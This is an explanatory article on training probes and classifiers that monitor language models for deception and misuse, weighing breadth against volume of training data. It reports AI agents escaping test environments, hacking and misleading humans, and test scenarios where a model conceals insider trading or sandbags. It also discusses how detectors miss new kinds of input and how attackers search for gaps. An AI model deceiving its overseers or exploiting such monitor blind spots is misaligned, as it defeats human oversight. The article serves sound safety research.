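# Training data breadth and volume in detectors of AI deception and misuse

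## Learned detectors and the problem of new behaviour

Developers use classifiers to monitor language models for deception and misuse. A deception detector scores what a model writes or does for signs that the model is misleading the people it works for. A misuse detector scores a user's request, or the model's reply, for signs that the user wants help with something harmful, such as a cyberattack. Most detectors learn from labelled examples, and they tend to do well on new examples that resemble those. They do less well on kinds of behaviour missing from the training data, such as a lie told for a new reason or a harmful request disguised in an unfamiliar way. Developers can prepare for such cases by collecting more kinds of examples, or more examples of the kinds they already have.

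AI companies now run both sorts of detector. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards around the company's Astra model, distinguishes severe cyber harm caused by a malicious user from harm caused by the model taking unauthorised actions with no malicious user involved. OpenAI counters malicious users with refusal training and classifiers, some of which work on the model's internal activations. These activation classifiers can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still generating it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A separate system of classifiers checks the model's reasoning and actions for the second kind of harm, and automatically halts activity that looks unauthorised.

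*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the misuse detectors that Google DeepMind built for its Gemini models, and gives the weakness of current refusal training as the reason for monitoring requests as well. The researchers chose cyberattacks as their test domain partly because requests for help with an attack are hard to tell apart from requests by people defending a network. The case for monitoring deception rests on recent incidents. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) cites AI agents that escaped their test environments, hacked companies and governments, and tried to mislead humans about it.

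### Three forms of detector

An activation probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that takes a language model's internal activations as input. The model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it revises at every layer. The model computes these anyway, so the only added computation is the probe's own.

A fine-tuned detector is a whole language model that developers train further to give the verdict. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) replaced the model's final layer, which normally predicts the next token, with a linear classifier. They then trained the entire model on labelled examples.

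A prompted detector needs no extra training. The developer gives a language model the text and an instruction, and takes the verdict from its answer. Kramár and colleagues parse the model's reply for a yes or no. McKenzie and colleagues supply two possible continuations, one for each verdict, and compare the probabilities the model assigns to them. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked GPT-5.5 Pro to rate, from 0 to 10, its confidence that another model had lied, and counted a rating of 8 or more as a lie. They gave GPT-5.5 Pro the other model's written reasoning as well as its answer.

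McKenzie and colleagues tested all three forms of detector on recognising "high-stakes" conversations, where a model's output might lead to significant harm. Their comparison of computing requirements also applies to detectors of deception and misuse, though high-stakes conversations are not exactly either. Probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, performed about as well as fine-tuned or prompted detectors of 8 to 12 billion parameters, with roughly a millionth of the computation. Larger prompted detectors performed better than both. Kramár and colleagues point out that monitoring every exchange with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of the service. For that reason, companies often use a probe first. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system in which a probe screens all traffic to the Claude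 models and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, using about 1% more computation.

The three forms of detector depend on training data to different degrees. A prompted detector isn't trained on detection examples, so its blind spots come from the underlying model and the wording of the prompt. Probes and fine-tuned detectors learn from examples their developers collected, so the make-up of the training set matters a great deal.

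### Training a linear probe

Building a learned detector starts with labelled text. For a deception probe, this might be several hundred model replies, each labelled y = 1 if deceptive and y = 0 if honest. Labelling takes care because deception ordinarily involves intent, and nobody can observe a model's intent directly. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid this problem by narrowing the target to knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. They train only on cases where something earlier in the conversation contradicts the statement.

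The developer then runs the language model over each text and records the activations at one layer, usually somewhere in the middle. McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 of 80, which they chose by trying out an early probe on held-out portions of their data. This gives one vector of several thousand numbers for every token. To get a single vector for the whole text, the developer averages over the T tokens:

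h = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

Averaging is simple and uses every token, but it can miss dangerous content in long inputs. Anthropic notes that this content may be a very small fraction of the text, in which case averaging it with the rest weakens its signal.

Next comes the fitting, by logistic regression. The probe has one weight for each number in h, collected in a vector w, plus a constant b, and its output is

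p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid squeezes that sum into the range from 0 to 1, so that a sum of 0 becomes 0.5 and a sum of 2 becomes 0.88. Training looks for the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

A deceptive reply that scores 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one that scores 0.1 adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it a text's activations lie.

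In this procedure, any property that separates the two groups of text will lower the loss, even if it has nothing to do with lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that in several published training sets for lie detectors, the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) alone is enough to predict the label.

Last, the developer picks a threshold, and the detector flags every text that scores above it. One common method is to score a large set of harmless texts and set the threshold so that only 1% of them exceed it. Kramár and colleagues instead minimise a weighted sum of false alarms and misses, with most of the weight on false alarms.

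### Measuring a detector

The most common measure of a detector, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose three deceptive replies score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three honest replies score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the nine possible pairs of a deceptive and an honest reply, the deceptive reply scores higher in all but one (0.4 and 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1. A value well below 0.5 means the detector ranks the examples backwards.

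A working detector needs a threshold, and two rates describe how well it performs at that threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless examples that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of positive examples that it catches. In the example, a threshold of 0.7 catches two of the three deceptive replies and flags no honest ones. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all three, but also flags one in three honest replies. Because moving the threshold to improve one rate tends to worsen the other, researchers often fix the false positive rate, typically at 1%, and report the detection rate at that setting. The false positive rate has to be low because nearly all real traffic is harmless. At 1%, a service with a million harmless exchanges a day would have ten thousand false alarms daily.

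A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many cases when its false positive rate is kept low. The best probe design of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On their test data, at a 1% false positive rate, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best language-model detector caught 55%. They conclude that such a probe could serve as a filter before closer checks, but could not be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

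### A probe for strategic deception

One experiment shows both the promise and the difficulties of the method. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a linear probe trained on very simple data could recognise deception in more realistic settings. They studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tried two training sets.

The first consists of true statements of fact, each appearing once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. The probe learns to tell the two cases apart from the activations over all but the last five tokens of the statement. Because the statement is worded identically in both cases, the probe can rely only on how the instruction has changed the model's internal state. No one in this data conceals anything, and there is no scenario, victim or motive.

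The second training set consists of short roleplays in which the model plays a character with a concrete reason to deceive another party or to tell the truth. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) uses a version with only 371 replies, of which 172 are deceptive, 59 honest and 140 too ambiguous to use.

The tests were much more elaborate. In the insider-trading scenario, the model acts as a stock trader, and the test is whether it honestly reports trading on inside information. In a follow-up, the model has already hidden what it did, and someone asks it to confirm that it used no such information. In the sandbagging test, the model has instructions to do badly on purpose on some tasks and to behave normally on others.

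Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 across their evaluation datasets. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on chat unrelated to deception, their probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive replies. That is a lot of transfer for a linear classifier trained on little more than a list of facts. They still judged the performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception", and there are several reasons to agree.

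One reason is that the harmless text used for the 1% figure was unrelated chat, not honest replies in the same tense scenarios. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), the team's own summary of the work, reports that the probe gives far lower scores to unrelated chat, and suggests that it may in part be detecting text about deception rather than deception itself. As one would expect from such a probe, it also flagged some honest confessions of earlier deception. The roleplay-trained probe had a related flaw, in that it separated deceptive replies well from honest ones but did not separate them from ordinary chat.

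The detection rates are also sensitive to how the threshold is set. When Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute rebuilt the probe, they found that the released code set the threshold from single-token scores pooled across all the harmless replies, whereas the published method first averages the scores within each reply. Correcting this reduced detection on the roleplay data, which also served as a test set, from 96% to 73.2%. The AUROC figures involve no threshold, so the correction does not affect the evidence that the probe ranks deceptive replies above honest ones. But it weakens the claim that the probe catches nearly all deceptive replies at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

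A prompted detector, in which GPT-4o was given the transcript and asked whether Llama had responded deceptively, did about as well as the best probes. Apollo Research adds that the team had spent more effort refining the probes than the prompt.

### When narrow training data is enough

The transfer from a list of facts to concealed insider trading suggests that narrow data can sometimes teach a probe something general. Other results with the same materials are less encouraging. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on the roleplay replies alone, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model. It reached an AUROC of 0.874 when the model had to confirm its earlier concealment of insider trading, 0.706 on the initial report, and 0.606 on sandbagging, which is not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Probes trained on examples from each test set reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, so the activations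 did contain the information needed to distinguish honest from deceptive replies. The roleplay data had led the probe to a direction that worked for only some of the scenarios. The instruction-trained recipe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues has since failed on some later tests too, and von Klinski and colleagues reported an AUROC below 0.5 on one of them.

More training data does not necessarily make a detector better either. Von Klinski and colleagues compared eight earlier probes. The one with by far the most training data, 129,776 replies, scored 0.906 at recognising falsehoods that a model told while playing characters such as a flat-earther, while the roleplay-trained probe scored 0.941. The two probes also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

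Hollinsworth and colleagues collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of scenario. Their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 at spotting hidden sabotage by AI agents, a setting far from most of its training data. But the dataset is larger and more varied than its predecessors, and the probe is more complex than a linear one, so it is unclear which of these differences produced the result. A developer with the budget to label a thousand more replies still has to choose between taking them all from existing scenarios and taking, say, twenty from each of fifty new ones.

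## What breadth, volume and novelty mean

A developer deciding between old and new scenarios is trading off two quantities. Breadth, K, is the number of different kinds of example in the training data, where a kind is a group of examples that share something, such as a scenario, a source or an attack method. Volume is the number of examples, which can mean either the number per kind, m, or the total, n. When every kind contributes equally,

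n = K·m.

When kinds differ in size, m is the average.

Suppose the developer already has 1,000 labelled replies, 100 from each of ten scenarios. Adding 1,000 more from the same scenarios raises m to 200 and leaves K at 10. Adding 20 from each of 50 new scenarios instead raises K to 60 and lowers m to about 33. Both totals are 2,000, so if one of the resulting detectors works better, the number of examples can't be the reason.

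### Why adding kinds also adds examples

Researchers often add whole new datasets of a standard size instead. If the developer adds ten scenarios with 100 replies each, both K and n double. If the detector then improves, the cause could be the new scenarios or just the extra thousand replies.

| Kinds (K) | Examples per kind (m) | Total (n) | Change from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
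| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | same breadth, larger total |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | more breadth, same total |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | more breadth, larger total |

Because n = K·m, changing K also changes m or n. A fair test therefore trains detectors on several combinations of K and m. Suppose doubling K at a fixed m raises AUROC by a, and doubling m at a fixed K raises it by b. Doubling K at a fixed n halves m, so if the two effects add up, AUROC changes by a − b.

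If only the total number of examples matters, a equals b. Adding datasets of a standard size will then look helpful, but the same number of extra examples from the old datasets would have helped just as much. If adding datasets improves the detector even when the total is fixed, new kinds of examples help more than further examples of old kinds. If it doesn't, the new kinds may still help, but no more than the examples the developer gave up for them.

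### Fixed total

In a fixed-total experiment, n stays constant while K rises and m falls. Huang, Mao and Qian (2025) provide an example from outside language models in *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*. They prepared 40,000 fake recordings from each of eight source datasets. A detector trained on an eighth of the recordings from each source consistently outperformed one trained on every recording from a single source.

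The best split can also depend on the labeling budget. *How to distribute data across tasks for meta-learning?* (2021) examines models that train on many small image-classification tasks so that they can learn a new task from a few examples. On one image collection, the best number of images per class was about 20 at small budgets but settled at about 7 at large ones. On another, it rose from about 5 to about 10 as the budget grew and stayed there. So beyond a certain budget, further labels were best used for new tasks.

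Hollinsworth and colleagues ran this kind of test on deception probes, and breadth mattered much less. They kept the number of training transcripts fixed, varied the number of scenario families from 1 to 28, and tested how well the probes detected hidden sabotage by AI agents. Of 108 comparisons between a smaller and a larger number of families, 16 showed a clear gain from more families and one showed a loss. Fifteen of the gains came from probes trained on 6,000 transcripts, mostly in comparisons with a single family. At 39,000 transcripts, the number of families changed the mean AUROC by at most 0.005.

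This result is limited in two ways. First, no family has more than 7,522 usable transcripts, so a few families cannot supply a large total, and the comparison at 39,000 transcripts was only between 14 families and 28. Second, the families are similar. In 19 of the 28, the researchers added a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to conversations from an existing dataset. A probe that learns to recognise a false answer to that question in one family may need little data from the others.

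### Fixed number per kind

Here m stays constant, so the total number of examples grows with each new kind. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) assembles 49 datasets of correct and incorrect answers and uses up to 800 training examples from each. A probe trained on one of these datasets gets at most 800 examples, while a probe trained on all 41 training datasets gets up to 32,800. A developer can compare the two probes to learn whether collecting more datasets is worthwhile, but not whether the variety of the data or its size made the difference.

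Varying m at a fixed K helps to separate breadth from volume. Liu and colleagues also reached high accuracy with an average of 10 examples per dataset, or about 400 in all, so volume is unlikely to explain their gains. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept all 28 families and increased the total from 39,000 transcripts to 152,980. The extra volume alone raised AUROC slightly on the largest Qwen model they tested, by 0.003 to 0.010 depending on the type of probe.

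### One kind left out

Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains a detector on all the datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. This directly measures how well a detector works on a kind of data that was not in its training set. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied the method to 17 datasets of harmful and harmless prompts, training each probe on 16 of them.

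The result does not measure the value of breadth, because every one of these probes trains on 16 datasets. It doesn't show how a probe trained on eight would have done, or whether more examples from the same 16 would have helped. The score also depends on which datasets remain. If the held-out dataset closely resembles one in the training data, the test is easy. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* by training on half of their lie types and scoring on the other half.

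The most informative experiments combine these approaches by varying K and m in the training data and scoring every detector on kinds that none of them was trained on. Huang and colleagues did this with ten test sets from outside their training data.

### What counts as a kind

K depends on what the researcher counts. "Diversity" can refer to variety in topic, scenario, motive for deceiving, writing style, conversation length, attack method, source dataset, or the model that wrote the text. A thousand false statements about a thousand cities cover many topics but may contain only one motive and one style. Topic variety may matter little for deception probes, since *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) attributes about 71% of the variation in their performance to the system prompt used in training.

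Lies alone can be classified in several ways. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) uses a benchmark that classifies lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about, such as the outside world or the model itself. The paper adds a third classification by form (fabrication, omission or exaggeration). Lies of the same form can have different reasons, as a model could omit a fact either to please a user or to hide its own sabotage. A dataset could also include all three forms but only one reason for lying.

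Attack method and source dataset are also easy to confuse. AdvBench and HarmBench are separate datasets, but both use the same method, a plainly harmful request. When Fomin left each out of training in turn, the probe caught 90.8% of the requests in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench, a difference that grouping the data by method alone would have hidden.

Different kinds of breadth can affect the same detector differently. In Huang and colleagues' speech experiments, training on recordings from more sources improved the separation between real and fake speech but could reduce accuracy at a fixed threshold. Adding speech generators raised accuracy at that threshold but affected separation less consistently. For text, in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) had four language models write training conversations for the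 same probes. The choice of model explained 5% or less of the variation in how many examples a probe needed, so a set written by ten models is not necessarily much broader, in any useful sense, than a set written by one.

### Coverage, difficulty and label quality

Breadth is the number of kinds of deception and misuse in the training data, however similar they are. Coverage is how well training on some kinds prepares a detector to recognise the others. One way to measure the difficulty of a single kind is to count how many examples of it a detector needs before it can recognise that kind.

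Checkervarty's experiments show that kinds of text can be about equally difficult to learn but differ in how well training on one carries over to the others. One set of probes learned to recognise high-stakes situations, and another learned to recognise replies that follow the user's instruction. In both sets, a typical probe trained on the kind it was tested on made half of its eventual improvement within 7 to 17 examples. But high-stakes probes trained on one kind scored a median AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds, while instruction probes scored 0.80. The high-stakes kinds were chatbot conversations, clinical documents, doctor–patient dialogues and records of software tool use. Although these look very different, training on any one of them could largely replace training on the rest.

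Label quality can distort a comparison in either direction. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labels of lies and honest answers, about 25% of the labels changed. They later found that combining datasets did not improve detection of new lie types, and suggest that some of the labelled lies may not have been lies. By contrast, Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of their labels are wrong. Adding a new kind with poor labels raises K but can still make a detector worse, and a reader who ignores label quality would attribute the failure to breadth.

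### Some hard cases

A dataset of ten thousand paraphrases of one insider-trading story has high volume but very little breadth. Counted by scenario, K is 1 and m is 10,000. The paraphrasing might keep a detector from relying on particular phrases, but every example has the same motive and the same concealed fact. If the detector will later be used to detect sandbagging, most of the paraphrases are nearly redundant.

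One scenario written in twenty styles has a K of 20 if you count styles, but 1 if you count scenarios. This breadth is useful if the developer expects familiar requests in unfamiliar styles, such as a request for malware written as a poem. It offers little protection against a model that lies for a new reason.

Forty trivia datasets may differ in subject, format and author, but they all involve one task. A detector trained on them may do well on a forty-first and still never learn what a false summary looks like. Liu and colleagues account for this by sorting their 49 datasets into 17 tasks and reporting results for tasks missing from the training data.

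Counting datasets can badly overstate breadth when many of them are wholly harmful or wholly harmless. Six of Fomin's 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely benign, so a detector can classify those examples correctly by recognising which dataset they came from. A stricter count would include only the six datasets that contain both harmful and harmless examples, because only these require the detector to tell the two apart.

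### Grades of novelty

Test data can differ from training data by varying amounts. They differ least when they are new examples of a kind in the training data, which researchers call in-distribution. Examples of a kind absent from the training data are out-of-distribution, a term that covers anything from a new dataset of a familiar attack to a new category of attack. Liu and colleagues separate these cases by drawing the training data from the same dataset as the test data, then only from other datasets for the same task, and then only from other tasks.

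Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 on new examples from known datasets and 0.912 on new datasets. Leaving out whole categories lowered the AUROC by a further 2.8 points, to about 0.88. Fomin did not measure performance in two harder cases: data from a later period, when users, models and tools have changed, and an attacker who actively searches for inputs that the detector misses. Fomin warns that a good leave-one-dataset-out score does not guarantee safety in either case.

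A score at one step is a poor guide to the next because the information that is enough at one may not be at the other. On familiar datasets, a detector can use formatting or phrasing peculiar to each source, which may be absent from a new one. Fomin's probe was 99.5% accurate on new examples from Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, and 97.9% accurate on new examples from another collection, SafeGuard. When the probe was trained without the dataset it was tested on, accuracy fell only to 96.7% on SafeGuard but to 79.4% on Mosscap, even though Mosscap's score had been higher.

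The drop can be much larger. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes for several types of truth and lying all scored above 0.95 on the type they were trained on, but one scored about 0.28 on other types, far worse than guessing. More novelty doesn't always lower the score, though. Fomin's probe did 9.9 points better on LLMail, a dataset of malicious instructions hidden in emails, when training excluded every dataset of hidden instructions than when it excluded only LLMail.

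Unlike the other steps, the last two can't be sampled fairly in advance, because future data does not exist yet and an attacker chooses inputs by their success against the detector. If a detector catches 95% of attempts and an attacker tries 100 variants with independent chances of success, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%.

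## The statistical argument for breadth and its premises

Whether a detector gains more from new kinds of example or from more examples of existing kinds depends on how similar examples of the same kind are. Pollsters have long faced the same problem. Interviewing ten people in each of a hundred villages teaches them more about a country than interviewing a thousand people in one village, because neighbours tend to resemble each other. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, give the formula for medical trials that assign whole groups of people to a treatment. Applying this formula to training data gives the main argument for breadth.

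### Effective sample size

Suppose a developer wants to find the direction in a model's activations that separates deceptive replies from honest ones. Each training example supplies a noisy measurement of one component of that direction. Measurement i from kind k is

x_ki = θ + u_k + e_ki.

Here θ is the signal shared by all kinds, u_k is an offset specific to kind k (perhaps every example in it is about money), and e_ki is noise specific to a single example. If the measurements have variance σ² and a fraction ρ of that variance is between kinds, then u_k has variance ρσ² and e_ki has variance (1 − ρ)σ².

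The developer estimates θ by averaging all n = K·m measurements. The average contains n independent noise terms but only K independent offsets, so its variance is

ρσ²/K + (1 − ρ)σ²/n = (σ²/n)·[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

For n fully independent measurements the variance would be σ²/n. The factor in square brackets, which statisticians call the design effect, therefore gives the cost of taking examples in groups. Dividing by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would be equally informative:

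n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

As m grows, the noise averages out but the offsets do not, so the variance never falls below ρσ²/K. However many examples the developer collects from each kind, the effective sample size therefore cannot exceed K/ρ.

If ρ = 0.2, five kinds with 800 examples each make 4,000 examples, but the design effect is 160.8 and the effective sample size is only about 25, almost exactly the ceiling of 5/0.2. Forty kinds with 10 examples each make 400 examples, with a design effect of 2.8 and an effective sample size of about 143. The broader set has a tenth as many examples but nearly six times the effective sample size. With only 10 examples per kind, the narrow set would still have an effective sample size of about 18.

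This advantage depends heavily on ρ:

| Share of variance between kinds (ρ) | n_eff, 5 kinds of 800 | n_eff, 40 kinds of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 445 | 367 |
| 0.05 | 98 | 276 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 143 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 73 |

The two sets are equally good when ρ is about 0.013. Below that, the kinds are so alike that the larger set is better. This may be why breadth made so little difference to the deception probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues, whose scenario families are much alike. People who design trials can look up typical values of ρ. For example, *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a range of 0.01 to 0.10 for trials of teaching programmes. A developer of detectors would have to estimate ρ, and would probably get different values for scenarios that differ in topic and scenarios that differ in motive.

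Hemming and colleagues describe a trial designed to test whether support workers could raise breastfeeding rates from 40% to 50%, with 20 midwifery teams available for each arm. Assigning women individually would have required 385 per arm. Assigning whole teams can give the same statistical power only if the number of teams per arm exceeds 385ρ. At ρ = 0.005, that threshold is about 2, and 22 women per team would be enough. At ρ = 0.07, it is about 27, so 20 teams would be too few no matter how many women each included. A developer with five scenarios and a large labelling budget could likewise find that no number of labelled examples per scenario is enough.

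The model is idealised. It estimates one shared number by simple averaging, whereas a detector fits thousands of weights at once. It also treats all kinds as equally relevant and ignores cost, although a new scenario usually takes more work than another example of an old one. So the formula gives a reason to expect gains from breadth but can't predict an AUROC. To get from the formula to a detector that works on new kinds, a developer has to accept four premises:

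- Some signal of deception or misuse is the same across kinds.
- Shortcuts differ between kinds.
- Future kinds resemble a random draw from the population that supplied the training kinds.
- The training method prefers features that are stable across kinds.

### A shared signal

Averaging over kinds is useful only if they share a common θ. They may not, because "deception" is a category people defined for their own purposes, and a model's activations need not follow it. If flattering a user and sandbagging a test produce different activation patterns, their average may describe neither. Researchers still disagree about whether deception has a single internal signature. The same problem applies to misuse, since a request for malware and a request for a poison may share little apart from being harmful.

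Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, state the premise in a form that allows for degrees. They assume that among the detectors a developer could train there is at least one, h*, with an error rate of at most τ on every kind:

err_k(h*) ≤ τ for all k.

The detector h* need not be the best on any particular kind. The running example uses an error rate of τ = 0.3, which represents a weak shared signal. Training on more kinds can help the developer find h*, but if no available detector has an error rate below 0.3 on every kind, breadth cannot produce one. An error rate of 0.3 would be far too high for a monitor that has to keep false alarms near 1%.

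### Shortcuts that differ between kinds

In the formula, the offsets are independent, so they cancel with enough kinds. An offset common to every kind does not cancel, and the developer mistakes it for the signal. This can easily happen when one team writes all the scenarios from one template. If the model lies only when the system prompt tells it to, all forty scenarios contain the same shortcut, and adding another from the same template will not expose it.

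Some training methods are meant to find and remove shortcuts by comparing different kinds of data. The best known, invariant risk minimisation (2019), looks for features for which the same classifier is optimal in every kind. A word that strongly indicates lying in one scenario but only weakly in another would need a different weight in each, so the method should discard it. This works only if the shortcuts vary, so *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, deliberately varies the strength of each shortcut from one training set to the next.

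How many kinds the method needs is the subject of *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020). In their model, each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and two groups of features. The signal features cluster around y·μ_c, which is the same in every kind. The shortcut features cluster around y·μ_k, which depends on the kind. The detector receives a mixture of both. If that mixture is linear and the shortcut features have s dimensions, invariant risk minimisation recovers the detector that uses only the signal if and only if

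K > s.

A weighted combination p of shortcut features appears stable under the method if p·μ_k = c·σ_k² in every kind, where σ_k² is the variance of the shortcut features in kind k and c is a constant. This gives K equations in s unknowns. If K is no larger than s, some combination generally satisfies them all. Using this combination along with the signal gives a detector lower training error than using the signal alone, so the method selects it. Each new kind adds an equation, and once K exceeds s, no combination satisfies them all.

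Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited examples of each kind, so in their model extra volume cannot make up for missing breadth. This is a very strong theoretical case for breadth over volume, but it requires a large number of kinds. If shortcuts took up only 100 of the thousands of dimensions in an activation vector, the developer would need 101 kinds, several times as many as the 28 families of Hollinsworth and colleagues. The theorem covers only the removal of every shortcut. In practice some shortcuts are much stronger than others, and a detector may improve a good deal once it stops relying on the worst few.

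### Future kinds from the same population

Gilles Blanchard, Gyemin Lee and Clayton Scott formulated the problem of learning from several related tasks in 2011. One of their applications was sorting blood cells. Each patient's sample has its own distribution of measurements, and software must learn from past patients' cells, which an expert has labelled, to label the cells of a new patient. In the terms used here, a patient is a kind and a cell is an example. Their model assumes that each kind is drawn at random from a population of kinds, and that examples are then drawn at random from that kind. It also assumes that training and test kinds come from the same population.

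*Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017), an expanded version of this work, limits how far a classifier's error on the training data can differ from its expected error on a new kind. Leaving out the terms for the level of confidence, the difference is at most about

A·(log K / m)^(α/2) + B/√K,

where A and B are constants and α, which is at most 1, depends on the method. The first term comes from having only m examples with which to estimate what each kind looks like. The second comes from having seen only K kinds, and m does not appear in it. Halving the second term takes four times as many kinds, and no number of examples per kind will reduce it. This is an upper limit, though, and the actual difference may be much smaller.

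The method also has an advantage over most detectors because it adjusts the classifier to a batch of unlabelled examples from the new kind. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) places it between methods that use no examples of the new kind and methods that train on them. A company monitoring its users would have such a batch only after a new attack had begun.

Blanchard and colleagues limit the average error over kinds, which can hide complete failures. As Dwork and colleagues point out, an average error of 0.25 could belong to a classifier that is perfect on three quarters of kinds and wrong about every example in the rest. They set a stricter target, an error below τ on nearly every kind, and train by minimising the error on the worst training kind. If some available detector meets the target with a little to spare, the share of new kinds on which the trained detector misses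 it is at most of the order of

d·(log K)² / K.

The number d measures how much the available detectors can differ in which kinds they handle well. It is the size of the largest set of kinds such that, however one splits the set in two, some detector does well on one part and badly on the other. When all kinds are similar, d is 1 and few training kinds are needed. Dwork and colleagues also prove that, over a slightly enlarged family of kinds, no method can guarantee a share of failures much below d/K. Ignoring constants and logarithms, halving that share therefore takes twice as many training kinds. Volume matters only until m is large enough to measure each detector's error on each training kind.

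All of these guarantees depend on drawing training scenarios at random, but researchers instead write the ones they can think of or reuse existing datasets. Attackers are a more serious problem because they look for the worst case. Even if a detector fails on only 1% of attack methods, an attacker who finds one of them can use it every time and share it with others. Breadth may lengthen the search by shrinking the share of methods that work, but a guarantee about the typical new kind of attack doesn't cover the one an attacker will choose.

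### A learner that prefers stable features

Training data varied enough to expose every shortcut helps only if the training method uses that variety. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, which can favour an unstable feature. Dwork and colleagues give an example with two candidate detectors. One has an error of 0.3 on every kind. The other has an error of 0 on half the kinds and 0.5 on the rest. The averages are 0.3 and 0.25, so ordinary training picks the second, even though it does no better than chance on half the kinds. Adding more kinds from the same population would not change those averages. A developer who instead minimised the error on the worst kind would pick the stable detector.

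Invariant risk minimisation was meant as a remedy, but the results of Rosenfeld and colleagues are also discouraging. When signal and shortcuts are mixed nonlinearly, they construct a detector that ignores the shortcuts on almost all the training data and nearly satisfies the method's test for stability. On a kind sufficiently far from the training kinds, it uses the shortcuts again. If a shortcut is reversed there, so that a feature that used to indicate lying now indicates honesty, the detector's accuracy can fall almost to zero. The proof shows that such a detector exists, but not that training will produce it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds a simple case in which the method selects a stable predictor that does worse on new environments. Methods of this family have also failed to help classifiers of prompt attacks.

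According to Rosenfeld and colleagues, a developer can rule out this failure if the training kinds roughly cover the space of possible kinds, but then ordinary training should work just as well. The remaining case for breadth is more modest: each new kind extends the region where the detector has relevant examples, even if it never isolates a universal signal.

### Evidence from image models

Researchers tested the value of varied training data on image models several years before they tested it on deception probes. OpenAI's CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million images with their captions, prompted most of this work. Most earlier models had learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Their accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, a careful re-creation of ImageNet's test set, while CLIP's fell by about 6.

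In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five explanations for CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the choice of images, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and the loss function. They measured "effective robustness", a model's accuracy on the altered test minus the accuracy expected of an ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet score. Earlier studies had found that training on a random subset of the data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which counted against training set size as the explanation.

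To test the role of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one set of models on the images with this text and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. The two sets were about equally robust, and both were far less robust than CLIP. The researchers then used YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does produce robust models. They trained a model on the images alone, and afterwards used the captions only to look for class names, which gave labels for 11.4% of the images. This model's effective robustness was similar to that of CLIP training on the full captions. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the altered tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP.

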